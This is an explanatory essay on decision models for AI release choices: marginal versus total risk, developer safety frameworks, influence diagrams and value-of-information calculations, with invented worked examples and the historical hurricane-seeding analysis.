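# Decision models for AI release choices and how framing changes their advice

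## Release choices and the parts of a decision model

A company that has trained a new AI model has to decide who may use it and on what terms. The choice is hardest when the same skill serves protection and harm: a system that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair the software and also the people who break into it. Decision analysts approach such choices by writing down the options, the uncertainties and the values at stake, and then computing a recommended option from them. That explicit account is a decision model. (The word "model" therefore has two meanings in this field, the AI system and the analysis of what to do with it.)

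### The options, and which ones a developer can take back

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. Four positions on this gradient matter most here. The developer can keep the model private. It can offer controlled access through a service that the provider can monitor, restrict or withdraw. It can grant a defender-first window, which some papers call a pre-release, when selected defenders, such as the makers of widely used software, have the model before its public release. Or it can publish open weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

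Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which distributed a model over BitTorrent. This file-sharing protocol leaves no single party in control of the copies. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own data.

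The other options are easier to reverse, but not completely. A provider can shut down a hosted service, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. A developer that keeps a model private can still release it later, but it may already be using the model internally. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they make those decisions. Whether a developer can reverse a defender-first window depends on what the defenders receive. The developer can end their access to a hosted service, but if they have the weights, a single leak makes the model public, as an open release would. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite Meta's LLaMA release of March 2023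 as evidence that restrictions on who may hold weights are hard to enforce.

Even when a model's weights are open, not everyone can run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, on one's own hardware took at least $200,000 worth of processors. Rented computers and smaller derived models lower that barrier, but an analyst estimating misuse still has to consider who is able to run the model as well as who is allowed to.

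### One release, written as a decision model

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The case and its numbers are invented, and kept small so that the parts of the decision model are easy to see.

The *options* are no release, controlled access and open weights. The *uncertain quantities* are what the developer does not know when it decides, such as how many attackers would use the model, how quickly defenders would patch their systems, and whether a rival is about to publish something similar. The *outcomes* are what may follow, which the example reduces to whether a serious attack happens within a year. The *values* put good and bad results on one scale. For instance, a serious attack might count as a loss of 1,000 units and ordinary use as a gain of up to 100. The *rule for choosing* is usually to pick the option with the highest expected value, which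 is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

| Option | Benefit from use | Chance of serious attack | Expected harm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 1% | 10 | −10 |
| Controlled access | 60 | 2% | 20 | 40 |
| Open weights | 100 | 5% | 50 | 50 |

With these inputs, open weights come out ten units ahead. Real analyses have many more uncertain quantities, and analysts usually draw the problem as an influence diagram, a graph that shows what depends on what. Analysts can also compute the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before deciding.

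### Three different ways to be wrong

The 5% in the bottom row may be wrong. Uncertainty about a number is the easiest kind to examine, because an analyst can raise the figure until the advice changes. Here the advice switches from open weights to controlled access once the chance of an attack under open release exceeds 6%. Parameter sensitivity is how far a recommendation changes when the numerical inputs vary and the model's form stays fixed. It is high in this case, since an error of just over one percentage point changes the advice.

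The model's form may also be wrong. The table gives each option a fixed chance of attack, with no account of where that chance comes from. Perhaps patches reveal to attackers where the holes were, so that a burst of defensive work makes unpatched systems less safe for a while. The table cannot represent this effect, and varying the 5% would not reveal the omission. A structural assumption is a feature of the model's form, such as a missing actor or causal route, that varying the numerical inputs cannot test. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction within risk analysis. It separates scenario building, which maps the causal paths from hazards to harms, from risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to each path. If scenario building misses a path, careful estimation of the others cannot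 correct the omission.

A decision model also depends on its framing, the choices people make before entering any numbers about which options, actors, outcomes, baseline, time horizon and objective to include. For example, the table leaves out the defender-first window, which gives defenders a head start before the weights are published. Suppose this option brings a benefit of 95, slightly reduced by the delay, and a 3% chance of a serious attack. Its expected value is 65, higher than that of any option in the table. The table omitted the best option even though none of its entries was mistaken.

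Framing and structure overlap. An analyst who leaves rivals out makes a framing choice that also builds in the structural assumption that rivals make no difference. It still seems worth distinguishing the two, because evidence bears on them differently. Observation could in principle settle the structural question of whether patches help attackers, but not the framing question of whether a company ought to count benefits to its competitors' customers.

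### What a release model has to fix in advance

There can be more than four options. Ziosi and colleagues list delay, restriction and further safeguards alongside deployment, and each of these can vary in degree.

The choice of actors can matter as much. Suppose a rival has already published a comparable model, which decision analysts would call a substitute: another route to an adequate version of the capability the developer may withhold. If the rival's model alone puts the chance of a serious attack at 4%, no release is worth −40 and controlled access is worth 20. Open weights stay at 50 if the chance of an attack under that option is still 5%. Their lead over controlled access therefore grows from ten units to thirty, even though the developer's own model has not changed.

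The time horizon matters because published weights stay in circulation. A one-year horizon leaves out attacks in the third year, when running and adapting the model may be much cheaper. It also leaves out defenses and research whose benefits take years to appear, so a longer horizon does not automatically favor caution.

The objective determines whose benefits count. Kapoor and colleagues credit open weights with spreading decision-making power, speeding up innovation and science, enabling outside scrutiny and reducing market concentration. Most of these benefits go to people other than the developer. A company that counted only its own revenue would enter a figure far below 100 for open release, and a government that counted only benefits to its own citizens would enter a different one.

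The baseline, the remaining choice, has produced the most argument.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Total risk is all the harm expected after a model is released. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what would have happened without it. NTIA based its 2024 analysis on marginal risks and benefits. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with comparable closed models, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines or small AI models, and beyond what already published weights make possible. The agency concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions permanently. One obstacle was that researchers mostly study models that are already released, so proof of a danger may come too late for a regulator to stop the release.

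Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for assessing misuse risk. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk and defenses that exist without open models, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defenses could counter the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, the marginal risk looked low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent.

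Marginal-risk estimates go out of date quickly. The finding about software flaws, from February 2024, explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defense would not shift dramatically. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra.

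A decision model has to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and account for what is lost by not releasing. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework is an incomplete guide to release decisions because it does neither.

In a pure expected-value comparison, subtracting the background 1% chance of attack from every row of the table changes neither the ranking nor the ten-unit gap. The baseline matters when the rule for choosing is a limit. For example, a developer might refuse any release with more than a 3% chance of serious attack. Open weights, at 5%, would fail. But if the limit applied to the *added* chance, and a rival's model already accounted for 4%, open weights would add only one percentage point and pass.

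The main objection to judging a release by the risk it adds to existing models is that small increases accumulate. Suppose six developers publish in turn, each adding one percentage point to the chance of an attack over the models already available. Each stays within a three-point limit, but together they raise the chance from 1% to 7%. Measured from the original 1%, the fourth release would already have broken the limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, for instance a world with only the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already out. Its review of developers' policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. The OECD's *AI openness*, a summary of a primer for policymakers, calls the slow rise in tolerated harm the "boiling frog" effect and advises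 against relying on marginal assessments alone.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published company safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The companies reason, with some force, that strict safeguards on their own model may protect nobody if a rival's equally capable model has weak ones. For misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. For accidents, such as harmful health advice, it mostly fails, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the models they *expect* from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

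Marginal risk is still a sound concept, because a developer that ignored substitutes would credit itself with preventing attacks that would have happened anyway. NTIA avoided the opposite error by noting that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

### How developers describe the decision now

Most developers of the most capable systems publish safety frameworks based mainly on thresholds, rather than anything like the table above. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey by an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two thresholds in sequence. A model crosses the first if it has a capability that could enable extreme harm without added safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards and uses the second threshold to judge whether the remaining risk is low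 enough to deploy the model or train it further.

Other industries set their limits on harm itself. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers instead use capability as a stand-in for risk, which leaves out much of what determines whether harm occurs, such as who the attackers are. Developers also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. Meta's framework calls for stopping a release or halting development, whereas those of Anthropic and OpenAI attach particular safeguards to each level.

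OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of a decision based on a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold because of preliminary evidence of critical cyber capability and a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The announcement gives no probability of an attack and no estimate of the delay's value. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is now rewriting its safety framework because its models are approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

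Some frameworks weigh benefits qualitatively. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps a table of capability thresholds but also requires a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the benefits justify the identified risks. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that it balances safety with innovation without specifying a method, and that every company assessed scored below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms outsiders could verify.

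Unlike an expected-value calculation, a threshold doesn't require anyone to put a number on the benefits of a release, but it cannot rank the options that pass. Expected value always yields a ranking, even when every option is terrible or the inputs are guesses. Ziosi and colleagues call cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical choices under high uncertainty. They also judge it and related techniques, including decision trees, to be largely untested for frontier AI.

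In 2025 and 2026 several researchers nevertheless built formal models of release. Such models can make a disagreement precise, which a phrase like "balancing safety with innovation" cannot. But adding one option to the small table above changed its advice, and introducing one rival tripled the winning option's lead. Is the advice of the researchers' models robust to such changes, or does it mostly follow from the modelers' choice of options, actors, baseline and objective?

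## How influence diagrams and value-of-information calculations work

Influence diagrams and value-of-information calculations are useful when a developer is uncertain about several things and could investigate some of them before deciding. Both methods are decades old and work only within the frame the modeler has chosen.

### Origins

Value-of-information calculations are older than influence diagrams. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), Raiffa and Schlaifer set out to make the theory of utility and subjective probability (a person's own degree of belief) usable on ordinary sampling problems, such as how many items from a batch a manufacturer should inspect before shipping it. They showed how to calculate what a sample is worth before it is drawn. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard extended the idea from samples to any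 uncertain quantity. He imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal the quantity for a fee, and asked what the highest fee worth paying would be.

Howard and James Matheson invented influence diagrams in the mid-1970s, a few years after they helped analyze whether the US government should seed hurricanes. Until then, analysts had mostly drawn decision trees, in which every possible sequence of choices and events has its own branch. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall that those trees were awkward to manipulate. They wanted a description that a computer could process and people without technical training could read.

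At first, analysts used influence diagrams only to describe a problem, and converted them to decision trees to solve it. Ross Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) removed that step with an algorithm that finds the best policy directly from the diagram. Computer scientists took more interest in a related model, the Bayesian network, which keeps the uncertain quantities but leaves out the decisions and values. Judea Pearl, who developed those networks, argues in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005) that the original influence diagrams lacked the formal basis needed for automated reasoning.

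### Nodes and arrows

Take a developer choosing between open weights and controlled access. The case is again invented. The developer does not know whether its model gives serious misuse uplift, meaning that it would substantially help people who want to cause harm, but it can run a test before it decides. The diagram has four nodes and four arrows:

- uplift → test result
- test result → release
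- uplift → value
- release → value

"Uplift" and "test result" are uncertain quantities, which analysts draw as ovals. "Release" is a decision, drawn as a rectangle. "Value" represents the benefits and harms, and its shape varies by author.

An arrow's meaning depends on where it ends. An arrow into an oval stands for dependence, as when the chance of a positive test result depends on whether there is uplift. An arrow into a rectangle shows what the developer will know when it chooses, in this case the test result. An arrow into the value node shows what the value depends on. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, warns against reading the diagram as a flow chart, or the arrows into a decision as everything the decision depends on. A good choice depends on the whole diagram, and the arrow from the test result shows only that the developer will have the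 result before choosing.

Leaving out an arrow between two ovals is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out a direct dependence whatever the numbers are. Drawing an arrow only allows for a dependence, which may turn out to be weak or absent once the modeler enters the numbers.

Shachter gives an example of a mistaken structural assumption. From 1956 the accepted model for bidding on contracts implicitly assumed that a company that knows its own bid learns nothing more about the contract's value from its competitors' bids. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell discovered the mistake by studying bids for oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico, where it had cost oil companies many millions of dollars. A company tends to win an auction when it has estimated the value higher than everyone else, so winning is a sign that the estimate was too high. In an influence diagram, the mistake would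 have been a missing arrow from the contract's value to the competitors' bids.

The direction of an arrow can matter too. A car's fuel level and gauge reading rise and fall together, so the arrow between them can point either way without changing any probability. But the arrow has to run from fuel level to gauge reading to show that pushing the needle won't add fuel. Similarly, if a developer trains its model to pass a misuse test and the training changes only how the model responds to the test, the uplift remains and the test becomes a worse guide to it.

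Rectangles represent the decision-maker's own choices. Shachter gives the example of a clinic deciding whether to offer a screening test. The patient's later choice of treatment is a decision in the patient's diagram, but in the clinic's diagram it is an uncertain quantity, drawn as an oval. By the same rule, the choices of attackers, rival developers and the companies that have to patch their software are ovals in a developer's diagram. This is a considerable simplification, because an oval has fixed probabilities, whereas a rival can work out what the developer is likely to do.

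Value-of-information calculations apply only to uncertainties that the decision does not affect. A patient cannot learn whether they will recover before choosing a treatment, because recovery depends on the treatment. Similarly, a developer cannot ask the clairvoyant whether a serious attack will happen, because that depends on what it releases. The modeler has to split the question into ones whose answers do not depend on the decision, such as whether an attack would follow if the weights were open and whether one would follow if access were controlled.

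### Working the example: perfect information

Suppose the developer puts the probability of uplift at 0.1. Open weights bring a benefit of 100 and, if there is uplift, harm of 600. Controlled access brings a benefit of 60 and, if there is uplift, harm of 40.

| Option | No uplift (90%) | Uplift (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Controlled access | 60 | 20 | 56 |

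The expected value of controlled access is 16 higher than that of open weights. Open weights score 40 higher than controlled access if there is no uplift and 520 lower if there is, so the advice switches to open weights once the probability of uplift falls below one in fourteen, about 7.1%.

Now let the clairvoyant reveal whether there is uplift. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from uplift to release. Nine times in ten the developer hears that there is none and publishes the weights, for 100. One time in ten it hears that there is uplift and keeps control, for 20. The average is 92, which is 36 more than the 56 it could expect without help. That difference is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. If p(s) is the probability of state s and U(a, s) is the value of action a in that state, then:

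EVPI = Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · U(a, s)

The two terms use the same numbers and differ only in the order of operations. With perfect information, the developer finds the best action in each state and then averages over the states. Without it, the developer averages each action over the states and then picks the best one.

EVPI is useful mainly as a ceiling. No test for uplift, however good, can be worth more than 36 units to this developer. (Reading the figure as a price also assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, so that a sure 36 units are worth the same to it as a gamble averaging 36.)

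### Working the example: an imperfect test

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one has a sensitivity of 80%, so it comes out positive for 80% of models with uplift, and a specificity of 90%, so it comes out negative for 90% of models without it. Shachter's method solves the diagram by removing one node at a time until only a number is left.

1. *Reverse an arrow.* The modeler has the probability of each test result given uplift, but the developer will need the probability of uplift given the result. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. A positive result has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, and the probability of uplift after it is 0.08 ÷ 0.17, about 47%. After a negative result it is 0.02 ÷ 0.83, about 2.4%.
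2. *Average over uplift,* which the developer will not observe before choosing. After a positive result, open weights are worth about −182 and controlled access about 41. After a negative result they are worth about 86 and 59.
3. *Choose the best action for each result.* The developer keeps control after a positive result and publishes after a negative one.
4. *Average over the results.* This gives 78.

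The test raises the expected value from 56 to 78, so its expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is 22. With r standing for a test result:

EVSI = Σᵣ p(r) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | r) · U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · U(a, s)

The same calculation fits in a small table. Each entry is the probability of a result multiplied by what the option is then worth.

| Option | Positive result (17%) | Negative result (83%) | Total |
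|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | −31 | 71 | 40 |
| Controlled access | 7 | 49 | 56 |
| Best choice for each result | 7 | 71 | 78 |

If the test costs money or delays the release, the developer subtracts those losses from the 22. In larger models, exact calculation takes too long, so analysts estimate the result by simulation. They draw a possible state and a possible test result, update the probabilities, pick the best action, and repeat thousands of times.

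A test's value depends on the developer's starting probability as well as on the test's accuracy. If the probability of uplift starts at 0.01 instead of 0.1, open weights are worth 94 and controlled access 59.6. Even a positive result then raises the probability only to about 7.5%, barely above the 7.1% tipping point where the two options are worth the same. Switching to controlled access therefore gains little, and the same test is worth only 0.2.

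The values of separate pieces of information cannot simply be added together. At the prior of 0.1, a second run of the test would raise the total value from 22 to about 27, adding only about 5. This assumes that the two runs make errors independently. If the test misses certain dangerous abilities every time, repeating it adds less, and a diagram without an arrow for that shared weakness will overstate the second run's value.

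Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, solves a medical problem with both methods. A physician sees whether a patient has a symptom and then decides whether to treat a suspected disease. The tree has 16 scenarios and takes 59 arithmetic operations to solve, including those needed to convert the probabilities first, while the diagram takes 49. The gap matters more as problems grow, since a tree for 50 yes-or-no variables would need more than a quadrillion scenarios. The best policy is to treat only patients who show the symptom, for an expected utility of 7.988. Shenoy's figures also imply that a physician who could not see the symptom would do best to treat nobody, for an expected utility of 7.94. Seeing the symptom therefore adds less than 0.05, even though it changes the decision for 31% of patients, because treating and not treating are almost equally good for those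 patients.

### The same example in a different frame

So far the developer has counted all the harm that people would do with its model. Suppose 70% of this harm would happen anyway, because the same people would use a substitute, and the developer now counts only the remaining 30%. If there is uplift, the harm falls to 180 for open weights and 12 for controlled access, and nothing else changes.

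| | All harm done with the model | Only the added harm |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 40 | 82 |
| Controlled access | 56 | 58.8 |
| Better option | Controlled access | Open weights |
| Tipping point for the probability of uplift | 7.1% | 23.8% |
| EVPI | 36 | 12.8 |
| EVSI of the test | 22 | 6.6 |

The advice reverses, and information loses about two thirds of its value. The developer has learned nothing new about its model.

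Subtracting the background chance of attack did not change the ranking in the earlier table, because it lowered every option by the same amount. Here the deduction is proportional, so it removes 420 units of harm from open weights and only 28 from controlled access. A proportional deduction is right if the figures of 600 and 40 describe damage done *with the developer's model*, most of which would otherwise have been done with something else. In that case, a developer that wants to know its effect on the world should use the second column, while one that holds itself responsible for whatever people do with its product, as a court might, would use the first.

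Whether to count only added harm is a framing question, but research could establish whether substitutes account for 70% of the harm. The answer matters because a developer that counts only added harm should still prefer controlled access if it believes the share is below about 29%.

A model that leaves out substitutes, as the first column does, assigns no value to learning about them. Suppose the developer counts only added harm and thinks the share is equally likely to be 70% or zero. Open weights are then worth 61 on average and controlled access 57.4. Learning the true share before deciding would raise the expected value to 69. That gain of 8 is larger than the gain from the misuse test in the second column.

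### Why free information cannot hurt a single decision-maker

In every case so far, the value of the information was zero or positive. For a single decision-maker, this is a theorem. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note by proving the theorem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's proof and traces its forerunners, among them Leonard Savage in 1954, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, and an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

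The table of test results above already contains the proof. Without the test, the developer has to pick one row and keep to it in both columns, so it gets 40 or 56. With the test, it can pick the better entry in each column. Choosing column by column can never come out worse, because the developer is free to pick the same row every time. If g(r, a) is the entry for result r and action a, then:

Σᵣ maxₐ g(r, a) ≥ maxₐ Σᵣ g(r, a)

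The left side is the value of deciding after the test, and the right side is the value of deciding now. They are equal only if the same action is best whatever the test result.

The information can be vaguer than a positive or negative result. Testers might spend a week with a model and end up merely more worried than before. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the theorem still holds in such cases, provided the decision-maker regards the coming change of mind as learning. Roughly, this means that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the decision-maker expects to hold afterwards. The example meets this condition, since 17% of 47% plus 83% of 2.4% is about 10%. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the geometric reason for the theorem. Each action's expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability, so the value of the best action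 is the upper edge of several straight lines. This edge bends upward, so averaging points on it gives a value on or above the edge.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell had already worked out when one test is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their prior probabilities and values. This is true exactly when the second test's results could be reproduced by randomly scrambling the first's. Having no test is the extreme case of scrambling, so Good's conclusion follows from Blackwell's.

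For many pairs of tests, neither meets this condition relative to the other, and the better test then depends on the values in the model. Compare the existing test with one that returns positive results more readily, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. In the original frame this second test is worth 19, slightly less than the existing test's 22. But if the harm from open weights under uplift were 3,000 instead of 600, the existing test would be worth nothing, because even a negative result would leave too much risk to publish. The second test would still be worth 7. A developer's estimate of the harm therefore affects which evaluations it should pay for, as well as what it should do with the results.

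### Where the proof stops

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general statement and examines the proof's assumptions. Some of the exceptions are mainly of philosophical interest, but others matter a great deal for release decisions.

The mildest limit is that the theorem guarantees only a gain of zero or more. The gain is zero when no result could change the action. For example, with a prior of 0.5%, a positive result would raise the probability of uplift to just 3.9%, and the developer in the original frame would still publish. The gain is also zero for a company that has promised customers a launch date and will keep to it whatever the testers find. Such a test may still help design safeguards or inform a regulator, but a model whose only decision is the release leaves out those benefits.

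The proof also assumes that observing something does not change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he lit it to check that it was. A developer that sends its weights to a dozen outside laboratories for testing runs a similar risk, because a leak from any one of them would permanently remove the option of withholding the weights.

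The value of a test also depends on the decision-maker expecting to respond sensibly to the result. Suppose the developer's managers would dismiss a positive result as a fluke and take a negative one as permission to publish. Testing would then always lead to open weights, worth 40, when the developer could have had 56 by keeping control and not testing.

A stranger exception arises in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what the act is a sign of. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expected the person to take it alone. Skyrms adds the offer of a free peek inside. An evidential decision theorist would presumably refuse, since anyone who looks will then take both boxes, and taking both is evidence that the million is missing. Few release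 decisions have this structure.

Other people's reactions are a much more practical problem. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that a community of identical people in a perfect market should jointly pay nothing to learn which future state will come about. This follows from the assumptions, although a blogger who quoted the passage in *social value of homo economicus* (2009) objected that it defies common sense. If the supply of goods in each state is fixed and everybody hears the news at once, prices change but nobody ends up consuming anything different. A person who heard the news alone could profit by trading on it, at the others' expense.

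Public news can even make everyone's prospects worse, as judged before the news arrives. Suppose one farmer's crop needs rain and another's needs sun. Before the season, both would gladly agree to share their harvests. If a reliable forecast comes first, the farmer it favors will refuse, so neither can insure against bad weather. Two AI developers might likewise agree to share the cost of repairing any damage their models do, as long as neither knows whose model is the dangerous one.

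In the release example, the test is positive 17% of the time. If a positive result became public and led rivals to rush out the same capability, causing a loss of 130 units, the expected loss of 22.1 units would cancel the test's entire value. An analyst can add this reaction to the diagram, but the theorem then no longer guarantees that the test won't leave the developer worse off, because getting the information has consequences of its own. The reaction could also be helpful, such as if software companies hear the result and start patching early.

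The last two gaps concern errors in the decision model. Suppose the test's real sensitivity is 30%, perhaps because the testers failed to draw out the AI model's full abilities, but the developer believes it is 80%. The developer still publishes after every negative result and expects a value of 78. The true expected value of this policy is 52, four less than without the test. As long as the developer believes the 80% figure, running the test does harm if its real sensitivity is below about 38%. A developer that knew the real figure was 30% would keep control even after a negative result and lose nothing by testing.

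Or suppose the decision model omits a state. The developer considers only uplift and no uplift, but there is also a 5% chance of *latent* uplift, which appears only after someone fine-tunes the published weights. Assume that the test comes out negative for such a model nine times in ten, as it would for a harmless one, that the harms are the same as for ordinary uplift, and that the probability of no uplift of any kind falls to 85%. Keeping control without a test is then worth 54, while testing and publishing after a negative result is worth 50.8. The developer thinks testing has gained it 22 units, but this plan is actually worth 3.2 units less than keeping control without a test.

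Neither loss would show in the developer's own calculation. EVPI and EVSI are averages over the states and error rates that somebody has written down, so they cannot measure the value of discovering that the list was incomplete. A low value of information is therefore a much less reliable argument for stopping than a high one is for investigating.

### When a little information is worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984) that, under certain smoothness conditions, the first small amount of information adds no value at the margin. The returns to information can therefore increase at first, rather than diminish from the start as one might expect. If the cost of information rises from the first bit acquired, buying a little is worse than buying none.

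The two-option example in the original frame is a starker case. If the test's sensitivity and specificity are equal, a single figure describes its accuracy, and at 50% the test is no better than a coin toss.

| Accuracy of the test | EVSI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.8 |
| 70% | 9.6 |
| 80% | 18.4 |
| 90% | 27.2 |
| 100% | 36 |

The test has no value up to an accuracy of about 59%, because even a negative result leaves the probability of uplift above one in fourteen. Beyond that accuracy, each additional percentage point adds 0.88 to the test's value.

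When the choice is a matter of degree, even a weak signal has some value, but that value grows slowly at first as the signal gets stronger. Suppose a developer is choosing how long a head start to give defenders, and its loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal length. A weak signal shifts its choice only slightly, and a slight shift near the best choice gains very little. In the standard statistical version of this problem, where the signal and the ideal length both follow bell curves, a signal with a correlation of 0.1 to the ideal length removes 1% of the expected loss, and one with a correlation of 0.2 removes 4%.

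Weak tests that are worthless individually may therefore be useful together. In the two-option example, one test with an accuracy of 58% is worth nothing, so a developer that valued such tests one at a time would run none of them. Two of these tests with independent errors are worth about 2.9, because two negative results are enough to justify publishing.

A developer whose probability of uplift is exactly at the tipping point is an exception, and gains from any informative test, however weak, because either result breaks the tie. How accurate a test must be to have any value also depends on the frame. If the developer attributes only 30% of the harm to the release, the test must be about 74% accurate.

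## Past uses: hurricane seeding, nuclear waste sites and medical research

Howard and Matheson worked on a study of hurricane seeding before they invented influence diagrams. The study is a useful test of these methods because meteorologists have since largely settled the scientific question behind it.

### The decision to seed hurricanes

From 1962 to 1983 the US government ran Project Stormfury, a set of experiments meant to weaken hurricanes. Aircraft dropped silver iodide into the clouds around the eyewall, the ring of tall cloud where the winds are strongest. Silver iodide freezes supercooled water, which is water still liquid below its freezing point, and freezing releases heat. The scientists came to expect that this would make clouds outside the eyewall grow into a new, wider one. Its winds would be slower because air circling farther from the center moves more slowly, as a spinning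 skater does with arms stretched out. Damage rises so steeply with wind speed that a reduction of only 10% would have been worthwhile, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

Project STORMFURY crews could seed a hurricane only if there was at most a 10% chance of its center coming within 50 miles of populated land in the next 18 hours, according to the U.S. Navy and NOAA's *Project STORMFURY Annual Report 1970* (1971). The reasons were partly scientific, since passing over land changes a hurricane and would have masked the effect of seeding. An earlier project had also set a bad precedent in 1947, when it dropped dry ice into a hurricane that was heading out to sea. According to Senesac's *Almost Science Fiction*, a history for the National Weather Service, the storm reversed course and struck Savannah, Georgia, and many people blamed the seeding.

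In August 1969 crews seeded Hurricane Debbie five times on each of two days. Its strongest winds fell by roughly 30% on the first day and 15% on the second. In *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes* (*Science*, 1972), Howard, Matheson and Warner North of the Stanford Research Institute analyzed whether the government should seed hurricanes that were about to hit the United States.

Their decision model has two options, seeding a threatening hurricane or leaving it alone, and three hypotheses about the effect of seeding. These are that it lowers the maximum wind by 15% on average, has no effect on average, or raises the maximum wind by 10% on average. Before Debbie, the analysts put the probabilities of these hypotheses at 15%, 75% and 10%. They then used Bayes' rule to update on the two days of falling winds, which gave 49%, 49% and 2%.

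Hurricanes also strengthen and weaken by themselves. In the model, the maximum wind of an unseeded storm is as likely to rise as to fall over 12 hours, and the change has a standard deviation of about 16%. The analysts estimated from past storms that property damage grows with roughly the 4.4th power of wind speed, so a 16% stronger wind nearly doubles the damage. They then worked through five representative outcomes for a storm that would do $100 million of damage if its winds did not change.

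| Change in maximum wind | Property damage | Probability if seeded | Probability if not seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | $336 million | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| +16% | $191 million | 14.3% | 20.6% |
| None | $100 million | 39.2% | 48.0% |
| −16% | $47 million | 25.5% | 20.6% |
| −34% | $16 million | 17.2% | 5.4% |

Expected damage is $116 million without seeding and about $94 million with it, and seeding costs $250,000. For every damage level in the table except the lowest, seeding also lowers the chance of damage that high or higher. Anyone who cared only about property damage would therefore seed, however cautious they were.

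Officials also had to worry that people would hold the government responsible if a hurricane got worse after seeding, even if the storm would have strengthened anyway. The analysts represented this as a "government responsibility cost", which they set at 50% of the property damage if a seeded storm's winds rose by 32%, 30% if they rose by 16%, and 5% if they did not change. Adding this cost brings the expected loss from seeding to about $111 million. Seeding is still the better option, but by only $5 million.

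The analysts advised the government to permit seeding in an emergency and to continue the experiments. They also argued that officials could not avoid responsibility by doing nothing, since an unseeded storm is more likely to cause severe damage.

The responsibility cost has a striking effect on the rest of the analysis, which one can work out from the same figures:

| | Property damage only | With responsibility cost |
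|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from seeding | $22 million | $5 million |
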